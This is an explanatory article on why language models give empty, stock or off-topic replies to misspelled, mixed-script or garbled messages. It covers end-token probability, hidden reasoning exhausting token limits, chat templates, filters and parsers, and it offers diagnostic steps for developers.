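# Empty, default and irrelevant responses of language models to noisy input

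## What counts as a noisy input and as a failed response

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People send these chatbots messages with typos, missing words, two languages in one sentence or a change of subject halfway through, and they usually get a sensible answer. Occasionally the model returns nothing, a stock phrase, or fluent text about something else. Researchers study these failures as part of robustness, which is roughly how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs vary. Ordinary typing errors mostly reduce a model's accuracy somewhat, while the direct evidence for empty responses comes largely from unreadable input, tight limits on response length, and particular models.

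Take someone who wants to boil an egg. The same question can arrive in at least four forms:

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Clean | How long should I boil an egg to keep the yolk soft? |
| Misspelled | how lnog shoud i boil an eg to keep teh yolk sfot |
| Half in another script | How long should I варить яйцо, чтобы желток остался мягким? |
| After an unrelated topic | My sister's train gets in at nine and the car needs petrol. How long should I boil an egg to keep the yolk soft? |

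"About six minutes in boiling water" is a good answer to all four. An empty response is one with no text visible to the user, whatever the cause. Empty responses occur in routine testing, including 41 of the 4,012 responses in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis. A default reply is a stock reply that would fit many inputs, such as a greeting, a refusal, or "Sorry, I didn't catch that. Could you rephrase?" An irrelevant reply is fluent text that does not address the input, such as three sentences on the history of railways. A paragraph on the nutritional value of eggs is closer to the topic but still irrelevant, because it doesn't give the cooking time.

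"About forty minutes" is a different matter. It addresses the question and gets it wrong, and ordinary accuracy scoring deals with that well enough.

### How a model produces a response

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe the basic loop. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

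$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the score of token $w$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, an adjustable setting. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Their toy example continues the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of four words. At a temperature of 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always produces "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it produces "all" in fewer than half of the runs. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95, and sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding.

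The choice of decoding method matters when counting failures. Under greedy decoding, an identical input gives an identical response, at least in principle (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) mentions floating-point arithmetic as one known source of differences between runs). Under sampling, a message can fail on one run and get a good answer on the next. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that the odd, very improbable tokens at the bottom of the distribution together come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

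Generation normally stops when the model produces a special end token or the response reaches a token limit. The end token is part of the model's vocabulary, so it has some probability at every step, including the first. A response that continues or repeats until it hits the limit is a runaway generation. Providers usually report how a response ended. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, lists a natural end, a token limit and a refusal among the possible reasons, and says that a natural end sometimes comes with no content.

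Before answering, many current models also generate reasoning tokens that the user does not see. OpenAI reports in its developer guide that a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. These tokens count toward the token limit, so the limit can cut a response off before any visible text appears.

The last piece is the chat template, which places control tokens in a chat to mark whose turn it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a popular library of open models, explains that the chat is still one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models may continue the user's message. A model given the egg question would then add a second question about eggs, which would be fluent and on topic but wouldn't answer the first.

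### Noise, garbled input and attacks

Noise here means a change in the form of an input that leaves the intended request the same. All three altered egg messages fit this definition. In the notation of *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), $(X, Y)$ is the original input and its correct output, and $(X', Y')$ is the altered input and its correct output. The alteration is noise when $X' \neq X$ but $Y' = Y$. For most requests, $Y$ has to be a set of acceptable answers, such as "six minutes" and "six to seven minutes".

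The literature often uses the word more loosely. Zhang and colleagues' survey of robustness research classes ambiguity and multilingual input, along with spelling mistakes, as "general noise", and deliberate attacks as "toxic noise". *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) uses the word more broadly still. Its noisy inputs contain keyboard-smashing, filler text and stray markup, and preserve only one to three topical keywords. The egg question might keep only "yolk" and "boil". Nobody could tell what the sender wants from such a message, so a poor score on it is no evidence about how a model handles typos. Text from which no reader can recover a request is garbled input, and results for it should be reported separately.

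Other researchers separate noisy wording from problems with the request itself, which is roughly the right distinction. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a layer of syntactic noise to simulated user messages with "intent intact", and treats contradictions and mid-request changes of mind separately. In *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, Chen and Yu (2022) built a taxonomy from a manual review of ten dialogue datasets. It separates typos, speech-recognition errors and disfluencies ("umm") from ambiguous meaning, and both from requests beyond what the system can do.

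*WaLLM* (2025) found spelling errors in 9% of the free-form queries that users sent to a general-purpose WhatsApp chatbot. It also classed 11% of questions as ambiguous because of either missing context or bad spelling, so that figure includes more than noise.

For experiments, researchers either collect errors that people made (natural noise) or have a program make them (synthetic noise). Belinkov and Bisk (2017) used both in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Their natural errors came from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays. Their program swapped adjacent letters (turning "noise" into "nosie"), shuffled the middle letters of each word ("nisoe"), shuffled the whole word ("iones"), or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"). They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on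 a scale of 0 to 100. On French, one system's score fell from 42.5 on clean text to 17.4 with natural errors, 8.3 with keyboard typos and 1.7 with fully shuffled words.

Those numbers don't prove that natural errors are milder, because Belinkov and Bisk had natural errors for only about 41% of the words in the French test text, while the keyboard typos went into every word. The systems are also nine years old. One of their failed translations is an early example of an irrelevant reply. A German speaker had no trouble with a sentence full of scrambled letters, but one of the models translated it into English about "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

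Natural errors are the better test material. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used them only for testing because they are closer to what a deployed system encounters. Synthetic noise is easier to produce in large amounts and at controlled intensities. For example, *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) inserted random punctuation at intensities of 10%, 30% and 50%, and separately substituted misspellings from a dictionary of real ones. Synthetic noise has also become more like natural noise. The typo generator in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) follows the keyboard layout of each language, and people judged whether its typos looked real.

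An attack differs from noise in how the edit is chosen. According to *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), adversarial attacks select small input edits that optimise an objective defined on the model. If a hurried typist writes "yokl" for "yolk", that is noise, but the same misspelling is an attack if someone tried five hundred misspellings and kept this one because it made the model fail. The failure rate on edits selected this way is close to a worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter failures. Chen and Yu considered the threat from adversarial actors overblown because they saw spam-like activity less than 2% of the time, but they were looking at curated datasets, and a public chatbot may well attract more of it.

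### Where the definition gets difficult

Someone who types "Why is the server now running?" when they meant "not" has sent a well-formed question, but not the one they intended. Spell-checkers have long had trouble with such errors. Lecture slides for Stanford University's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* distinguish non-word errors such as "graffe", which a dictionary catches, from real-word errors such as "three" for "there", which almost always need context to catch.

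If the message continues "I've restarted it twice and the page still won't load", a careful reader will notice the typo. The typo is then noise, and the right answer explains why a server might not start. Without that context, $Y' \neq Y$, and a model that explains why the server is running has not failed. Two messages therefore make "the same request" only if a careful reader of each whole message would understand them the same way. A response is not a failure because it misses an intention that the text gives no sign of.

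Automatic noise generators create this problem in a way that is easy to miss. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers to test whether a model would still grade them correctly, and swapping in synonyms harmed grading the most. Based on two of the answers it counted as wrongly rejected, the paper reports that the model can mark an answer down when a synonym changes its meaning or breaks its grammar. If the meaning did change, the lower grade may be correct, in which case the experiment counted a correct judgement as a failure.

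A sentence with two readings is a separate problem. "Translate the letter to my aunt in French" might ask for a translation into French, or for a translation of a letter that is already in French. There is no error in it and no cleaner version underneath, so it isn't noise. Acting on either reading is defensible and so is asking which one the user wants, while a stock refusal or a paragraph about Paris would fail under both. Two runs that settle on different readings are not a sign of trouble by themselves. (Noise can create ambiguity, of course, as when a missing comma leaves two ways to read a list. Then it is the $Y' = Y$ condition that has failed.)

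A random string is the clearest case of noisy input, and it reverses the usual scoring because the right reply is to ask what the user meant. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sent models short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request in them. The models often wrote that they should ask for clarification, then kept generating text. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, drafted a polite note asking the user to send the message again, marked it as final, and redrafted it repeatedly until it reached the cap of about 20,000 tokens. Another, Nemotron-3.5, generated more than 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning before asking, briefly and clearly, for clarification. Eshra and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

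"Could you rephrase that?" is thus the correct response to a random string but a failure in response to a misspelled question about eggs. A list of bad phrases can't identify failures, because whether a response fails also depends on the input. The graders in *WaLLM* applied a similar rule to refusals, accepting those that explained why. Even an empty response might suit a message that asks for no reply, but such messages are so rare that counting every empty response as a failure will seldom be wrong.

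### Average, spread and rare disasters

A model can be unreliable in ways that a single average score doesn't show. For example, three models might each respond to the same 1,000 noisy messages, and a grader might score every response from 0 to 100 points, giving 0 to any response that contains no answer. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average.

| Model | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Responses scoring 0 |
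|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 on every message | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 on 500 messages, 60 on 500 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 100 on 40 messages, 80 on 950, 0 on 10 | 80 | 8.9 | 10 |

If the job needs 90 points, all three are unfit. Model A's only problem is its low average, while model B's users also can't predict what they will get. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* takes this point from flight software and reactor protection, where an acceptable average is still a problem if high variance makes outcomes unpredictable. Its framework therefore separates consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs) from robustness (graceful rather than abrupt decline when conditions change). Model B could lack either one, since the table doesn't show whether its 60s come from the wording of particular messages or from chance between runs.

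Model C's standard deviation is less than half of model B's, yet model C is the only one that ever leaves a user with nothing. A tester who drew 100 messages at random would expect one such failure on average, but would have a probability of about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) of seeing none.

The tail probability, which Eshra and colleagues set out to estimate, does distinguish model C from the other two. It is the probability, under a stated distribution of inputs, that a response is at least as bad as a chosen threshold. With the threshold at a score of 0 and these 1,000 messages as the distribution, it is 0.01 for model C and zero for the other two. It could be very different for model C if more of the messages were random strings.

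## How a model comes to return an empty response

Empty responses look the same to users, but the records behind them can differ a lot. A provider's software returns each response with a stop reason, a count of the tokens generated, and one or more content fields that hold any text. These usually show whether the model ended its response immediately, used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning, or wrote an answer that another program lost.

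### The end token comes first

A model can produce the end token before anything else. The record then shows a natural end, about one output token and no text.

Much of what researchers know about this comes from machine translation. Translation systems usually rely on beam search, which extends several partial translations and keeps only the most probable few (say ten) at each step. Beam search is fast, but it can miss the model's most probable translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds it. Checking every candidate is impractical, since a 32,000-word vocabulary allows about 10^90 different 20-word outputs. But each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

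They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one. Greedy decoding and ordinary beam search never returned an empty translation for the same sentences and scored about 30 BLEU, while the exact search scored 2.1. The usual methods worked because they failed to find the most probable translation. In three other translation models, the empty translation was the most probable one for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

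The problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all of those above 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the source, exact search tended to return translations 30% to 50% as long as the source. The model is therefore biased towards short outputs in general, and the empty output is the extreme case.

The reason is mostly multiplication. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and of the end token that follows them:

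$$P(\text{reply}) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})\,P(\text{end} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$$

The probability of an empty reply has only one factor, the probability of the end token at the first step. A good 20-token reply whose tokens have a geometric average probability of 0.5 has a probability of at most $0.5^{20}$, or about 1 in a million. If the end token's probability at the first step is 1 in 10,000, the empty reply is about a hundred times as probable as any single reply of this kind.

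Sampling still returns the empty reply only once in 10,000 runs. The other 9,999 produce non-empty replies, each improbable on its own, from an enormous number of possible ones. Greedy decoding never returns the empty reply here, because some ordinary word must have a probability higher than 1 in 10,000 at the first step.

An empty reply can be more probable than a long one even when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the long reply. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, the empty reply becomes the more probable one once the other reply reaches 14 tokens. At 0.9 per token, a 200-token reply still has a probability below 1 in a billion.

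### Why the end token has any probability at the start

Even a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the end token at the first step is a little odd in a translation model whose training data contains no empty translations. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) trained models on data with every empty sentence removed and proposed two causes.

One is label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence. Instead of training the model to give the correct token a probability of 1, it aims for a slightly lower figure, here 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other tokens in the vocabulary. In German-to-English translation, this lowered the average log-probability per token of the correct translation from −0.40 to −0.51. For a 20-word sentence the effect adds up:

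| Training | 20-word translation | Empty translation | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | −8.0 (about 1 in 3,000) | −8.94 (about 1 in 7,600) | The full translation |
| With label smoothing | −10.2 (about 1 in 27,000) | −9.41 (about 1 in 12,000) | The empty translation |

Label smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable in this case. It won because the full translation lost more.

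Label smoothing can't be the main cause, though. Without it, a very wide beam search still returned empty translations for 43% of the test sentences, against 52.5% with it. The other proposed cause, the shared end token, looks more important. Models use the same end token after a sentence of three words and after one of thirty, so they learn that it is a common token with no fixed position and give it some probability even at the first step. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving every sentence length its own end token, and the share of empty translations dropped from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also left the new end tokens out of label smoothing, which may account for part of the drop. In English-to-German, they kept only the more common half of target lengths for each source length in the training data, and empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 1%.

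Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a model with no errors at all could have the same problem. Imagine $N$ equally good replies to a message, and training data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the replies are blank. A perfect model reproduces those proportions, so the blank is its single most probable reply whenever

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}$$

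If a model has a million equally likely good replies, a blank becomes the most probable single reply once its rate is slightly above one in a million. The paper's example is a scientific abstract, assumed to have $2^{100}$ acceptable versions. If the contamination consists of ten bad outputs, a combined rate of one in a trillion is far more than enough to make one of them the most probable output, though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion runs.

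Their measurements fit this account fairly well. The most probable output of a Chinese-to-English translation model was empty for 57.7% of its inputs. For longer source sentences, the empty output became less probable, but it was more often the most probable output because the probability of each full translation fell faster. The most probable output of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model not trained as an assistant, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer.

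The two explanations are compatible. Shi and colleagues had no blanks in their training data, so their models' first-step end tokens must have been errors. Yoshida and colleagues show that a model without such errors could still return an empty response if its training data contained even a few blanks.

### What this means for chat models

The 70.7% describes what an exhaustive search would find. It is not a failure rate, because chat services sample or decode greedily. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and full responses, the most probable output was empty for 16% and 7.7% of the same prompts, and those prompts were generally open-ended requests. Yoshida's 2023 dissertation, *Making the Most of your Model*, compared each prompt's most probable output with five sampled replies. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the most probable output tended to be empty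 only where the sampled replies had low probabilities, as one would expect for prompts with many acceptable answers.

All of these models are small and old by current standards, and the findings don't carry over to a current chat model as numbers. What does carry over is the arithmetic. Under plain sampling, the rate of empty responses from this cause is exactly the probability of the end token at the first step. If it were 1 in 10,000 on average, a service handling a million messages a day would return about a hundred blanks. Anyone with an open model can read this probability directly from the first step, without waiting for a blank to turn up. (In a model that reasons first, the step to check is presumably the one just after the reasoning ends.)

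Temperature also affects how often a model returns an empty response. If the most probable first word has a probability of 0.5 at a temperature of 1 and the end token has 0.0001, the ratio between them is 5,000 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares that ratio, to 25 million to 1. Raising it to 2 takes the square root, which is about 71 to 1.

### Hidden reasoning uses up the token limit

With models that reason before answering, a much more mundane cause is available. Call the number of reasoning tokens $R$, the number of answer tokens $A$, and the token limit $L$. If the reasoning comes first and counts toward the limit, there are three possible results:

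$$\begin{aligned} R + A \le L &: \text{complete answer}\\ R < L < R + A &: \text{answer cut short}\\ R \ge L &: \text{empty response} \end{aligned}$$

The length of the answer doesn't matter in the last case. "About six minutes" is only a few tokens long, but a model that uses 500 tokens to reason about egg sizes and altitude will reach a 400-token limit before it answers.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of its developer documentation, describes this outcome. The response has the status "incomplete", with the output token limit given as the reason, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. The usage record lists reasoning tokens separately. In the page's example, a response used 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them for reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. If all the reasoning had come first, a limit of 1,100 tokens would have cut the answer off about halfway, and a limit of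 1,000 would have left no answer. OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

Developers run into this regularly. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes running the same prompt on GPT-5.2-Codex five times at each of several settings. With a 400-token limit, none of the five responses was blank at low reasoning effort, two were at medium effort, and all five were at high effort. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, another developer traced stalled responses to the token limit after noticing that they always used exactly 2,048 tokens. Posts like these show what the failure looks like but not how common it is, because people write them when something has broken.

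A few research projects measured the rate of empty responses while studying something else. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B in a system that adds background text from a knowledge base to users' questions. Under a limit of 1,536 tokens, 42 of 234 responses (17.9%) came back empty because the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit. In a companion experiment under the same limit, between 36% and 50% of responses were empty, depending on the background text. O'Hare then reran that experiment with a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192 for any empty response. The rate fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%, which strongly suggests that the token limit was the cause.

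*Same question, different history* (2026), a study of language and national identity in models' answers, had similar trouble with the model GLM-5.1. With reasoning on and a fixed limit, the model gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time. With reasoning off, that rose to about 95%. (The incomplete answers included truncated ones as well as empty ones.)

A high token limit doesn't always prevent empty responses. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, allowed 32,768 tokens, but some responses still used them all on reasoning and gave no answer. Such responses are also runaway generations, and raising the limit further may only make them more expensive.

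Providers also differ in whether they count reasoning tokens toward the limit. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, three of six pilot calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the limit before the answer was complete. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls and still finished, because its reasoning didn't count toward the same limit. The inequalities above don't apply to such a model, and two models with the same limit may have different amounts of room for the answer.

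The context window, the total amount of text a model can handle at once, is a second limit. Input and output share it, so a long conversation can leave little room for a response. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested models on spatial tasks that took many steps, and 29.5% of Gemma-4's attempts at active exploration overflowed its context window. Anthropic gives this kind of overflow its own stop reason, separate from the one for the developer's token limit.

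### The conversation already looks finished

Anthropic's documentation describes another kind of empty response, in which Claude ends its turn normally after two or three output tokens and returns no content. This typically happens after Claude receives a tool result. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator. The model writes the call, and the developer's software runs the tool and sends the result back in the next message.

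In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678, Claude calls a calculator, and the software returns 6912. The developer has added the text "Here's the result" after the tool result, and Claude ends its turn without writing anything. According to Anthropic, when user text follows every tool result, Claude picks up the pattern and ends its turn to follow it. The other common cause is sending Claude's finished response back to it with nothing added.

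Here too, the end token comes too early. When an end token has a first-step probability of 1 in 10,000, running the request again will almost certainly fix the problem. But in this case the conversation itself makes the end token probable, so running it again is likely to return another empty response. Anthropic therefore advises against retrying without a change. It recommends removing the extra text after the tool result and, if that doesn't work, adding a new user message such as "Please continue".

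### The text is lost outside the model

Sometimes the model generates text that is lost before it reaches the user. Safety filters remove it deliberately. When Anthropic's classifiers block a response, it arrives with the usual HTTP success code and a stop reason of refusal, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the block. OpenAI instead marks the response as incomplete. That status is ambiguous on its own because, according to *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, the reason can be either the token limit or a content filter.

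A model can return an empty response when the software running it uses settings chosen for another model. One such setting is the stop sequence, a string at which the software halts generation, such as a line break for tests that expect a one-line answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a cybersecurity test that used a line break in this way. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it answers, so the software stopped it before it reached an answer. Removing the stop sequence, allowing enough tokens and stripping out the reasoning before scoring raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

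A wrong chat template can have a similar effect, because the model receives control tokens in an arrangement that did not occur in its training data. It may end its turn immediately, or write text that the software mistakes for part of the template and discards. Berriche and colleagues also report that one of the ten models they tested had an incompatible template, and that there was a 48-point gap between that model and comparable ones.

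The next possible cause is the parser, the program that extracts the answer from the raw response. *Seeking in Space* found responses whose final message was empty while the reasoning field held a well-formed reply. Its evaluation software recovered and scored those replies, but a chat application that displays only the final message would have shown a blank. A response may also consist of a tool call and no text, which is normal as long as the software then runs the tool. Some of Anthropic's sample code returns an empty string when it finds no text in a response, so a developer who copied it without handling tool calls would see blanks even when the response was normal.

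Finally, a response can be empty because the service failed. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports one request to a Gemini model for which the record held neither an answer nor a token count. The record doesn't show whether the error arose in sending the response or in decoding it.

The record can also point to the wrong cause. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a developer reports turning reasoning off, setting a limit of 100 tokens, and getting an empty string with all 100 tokens counted as reasoning. A second person reproduced it. A third argued that the model had been writing visible text, and that the interface withholds any unfinished answer and counts it as reasoning. If so, a fault outside the model produces the same record as a model that used up its limit on reasoning. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*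 describes a response that was marked complete even though a 200-token limit had cut it short.

### Finding the cause

No single field is fully reliable, then, but together they narrow things down. These are the typical traces:

| Cause | Recorded ending | Output tokens | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token comes first | Natural end | About 1 | A rerun usually succeeds |
| Reasoning uses up the limit | Token limit | Equal to the limit | Nearly all counted as reasoning |
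| Conversation looks finished | Natural end | 2 or 3 | Last message is often a tool result |
| Safety filter | Refusal or content filter | Varies | Policy category, if the provider gives one |
| Stop sequence fires early | Stop sequence, or natural end | Few | Generation halts at the same string each time |
| Parser drops the text | Natural end | As many as a normal answer | Text in another field of the raw response |
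| Service fails | Error, or nothing | Often missing | Error code or timeout |

A developer with an empty response can work through them in this order:

1. Save the raw response before any other program touches it. If there isn't one, or it contains an error code, look at the service and the network first.
2. Search every field of the raw response for text or a tool call. If the answer is there, the parser or the display lost it.
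3. Read the stop reason. A refusal, a content filter or a stop sequence more or less settles the question. With Anthropic's streaming interface, which delivers a response piece by piece, the stop reason arrives only towards the end, so software that stops listening early will never record it.
4. Compare the output tokens with the limit, whatever the status says. If they are equal, run the identical input again with a much higher limit. An answer on the second attempt points to the limit, and another response that runs to the ceiling suggests a runaway generation.
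5. If the response ended naturally after a few tokens, look at the end of the conversation. Remove any text that follows a tool result and try again.
6. If no tool was involved, rerun the same input several times. At a first-step probability of 1 in 10,000, two independent empty responses in a row would occur once in 100 million pairs, so a repeat almost rules out chance. Then check the exact sequence of tokens that reached the model against its chat template. (Greedy decoding is an exception, since it will repeat an empty response every time.)

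The cause of an empty response can remain permanently uncertain if the software doesn't record enough about it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports one empty response from Claude Sonnet 5 that had used 4,096 output tokens, exactly the limit. The model seems to have used them all on reasoning before it could answer, but the software hadn't logged the stop reason, and the paper describes the record only as consistent with that explanation. *The LALA Benchmark* has 22 blank answers from a single model that its records don't explain.

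### Which causes noise can set off

Noise most plausibly causes empty responses by making the model reason until it reaches the token limit. This happens if noise lengthens the reasoning by a factor of at least $L/R$, where $L$ is the limit and $R$ is the usual length of the reasoning. A model that normally reasons for 1,000 tokens returns nothing under a limit of 1,536 if noise makes its reasoning just over half as long again. Under a limit of 25,000, the reasoning would have to become 25 times as long.

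Several results suggest that altering a question lengthens the response. *MSCR* (2025) replaced words in mathematics problems and found that most of the altered problems drew longer responses, some four to ten times as long. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) removed a necessary piece of information from questions, and reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens, often guessing repeatedly at what the user had meant. A possible reason comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use tools, which found that reasoning models often mistook noise for a meaningful signal and built elaborate explanations around it.

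This evidence is not quite about typos, because *MSCR* chose its replacements as an attack and a missing premise changes the question. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary misspellings and found that keyboard errors in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points at high reasoning effort. The larger drop would fit equally well with longer reasoning running into a limit or with longer reasoning going wrong, and accuracy scores can't separate the two because they treat blank and wrong answers alike.

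O'Hare's experiment comes closest to a direct test, but it gives the hypothesis little support. The paper states that a longer or noisier prompt lengthens the reasoning, but it doesn't analyze prompt length, and empty responses didn't become more common as the text became more disordered. Under the 1,536-token limit, 24 of 56 responses were empty with the correct background text, 28 with irrelevant text, and 20 with the correct text shuffled. With the higher limit, fluent but meaningless background text produced one empty response and the correct text produced three. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the token limit had a far larger effect than the text.

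Eshra and colleagues found that random strings made Qwen3.5-9B generate text until it reached its output cap. They also found inputs that led GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate excessively long responses, and any such response will hit a tight output limit.

The case for the other causes is weaker. Noise could in principle raise the end token's probability at the first step, but the translation research doesn't show that it does. A confusing message may well have more acceptable replies than a clear one. The probability is then spread over more replies, so the empty reply is more likely to be the most probable single one. But its own probability doesn't change, so sampling would return it no more often. Typos have no obvious connection with tool results, although Anthropic does warn about stray text pasted after a tool result. Mixed scripts might trigger a filter or break a parser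 that can't handle the characters. This is a guess, but it is easy to check because the raw response would still contain the text or the filter's name.

To test whether noise causes empty responses by making the model reach its token limit, a developer can send clean and noisy versions of the same requests under both a low limit and a high one. If it does, the noisy versions should come back empty more often than the clean ones under the low limit, and most of that difference should disappear under the high limit.

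## Default replies and irrelevant replies

A provider's record can show why a response came back empty, but it shows little about default or irrelevant replies. These usually end naturally, use an ordinary number of tokens and contain readable text. Finding them requires comparing each reply with the message it answers.

### The swap test

A reply is a default reply if it can be placed under a message about something else and a reader who sees only the new pair can't tell that the reply came from elsewhere. For example, "Sorry, I didn't catch that. Could you rephrase?" works as well under a misspelled question about tax as under one about eggs, but "About six minutes in boiling water" would look out of place under the tax question.

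Repeating the swap gives a number. For a reply $r$ and $n$ unrelated messages $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$,

$$D(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{fit}(r, x'_i)$$

where fit is 1 if the reader accepts the pair and 0 otherwise. A default reply scores close to 1 and an ordinary answer close to 0. The messages should differ in kind as well as in subject. "Yes" fits most yes-or-no questions and "B" fits most multiple-choice ones, so swapping only among such questions would make good answers look like default replies. An irrelevant reply usually scores close to 0 as well, but it doesn't fit its own message either.

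Default replies come in several kinds:

| Kind | Example | Who wrote the words | What might get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | "Could you rephrase that?" | The model | A clearer message |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | The model | Different wording, sometimes |
| Filter block | "This response is unavailable." | The application's developer | Removing the blocked turn |
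| Stock text | "Hello! How can I help you today?" | The model or the developer | Sending the message again |

Users can't always tell whether Claude refused or Anthropic's classifiers stopped the response. Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, but when the classifiers stop a response, no refusal message comes with it and the developer has to supply one.

Clarification requests and refusals can also be hard to separate. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked models for a one-sentence response to unfinished sentences such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Gemma-3-12B failed to comply 1,743 times. Of those replies, 38 were outright refusals and 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The model could often respond without more text, since it complied with 706 of the fragments under some versions of the instructions but not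 others. Haq and Saldías therefore counted the evasions as refusals, which seems right. Counting only outright refusals would have missed 98% of the failures.

### When a default reply is a failure

The argument that a default reply to a noisy message is a failure has three premises:

1. A careful reader could recover the request from the message.
2. The model can do the task.
3. The reply doesn't help the sender.

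All three conditions hold when a model responds to "how lnog shoud i boil an eg" with "Could you rephrase that?" If any of them is false, asking the user to rephrase is correct.

The first premise is false when a user writes "fix this" and attaches nothing, because there is no request to recover. "What would you like me to fix?" is about the best reply available.

The question "wen dose my trian leave" is easy to read despite its misspellings, but a model that doesn't know which train the sender means can't answer it, even with the spelling corrected. It should ask which train.

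The third is false when a wrong guess would be expensive. Suppose that a model with access to someone's files receives "delte the backups form march". If its reading has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a mistake costs $L$, and asking costs $c$, then it should ask whenever

$$pL > c$$

If there is a 2% chance of an error that would lose eight hours of work, acting immediately loses 9.6 minutes on average, while answering a question takes the user perhaps 20 seconds. For the egg, a 2% chance of wasting ten minutes loses 12 seconds on average, so the model should just answer.

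The best questions in these cases are specific. "Do you want me to delete all the backups from March?" isn't a default reply, because it would make no sense as a reply to a message about trains.

A tester can check the second premise by sending the clean version of the message. If the model fails on that too, it has some other problem. Checking the first premise requires a human reader who hasn't seen the clean version, because misspelled text is much easier to read for someone who already knows the intended wording.

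### Whether models ask when a message is unclear

Recent evidence suggests that models ask for clarification too rarely. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. When Su and Cardie asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When they just asked the question itself, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding background passages made clarification requests even rarer.

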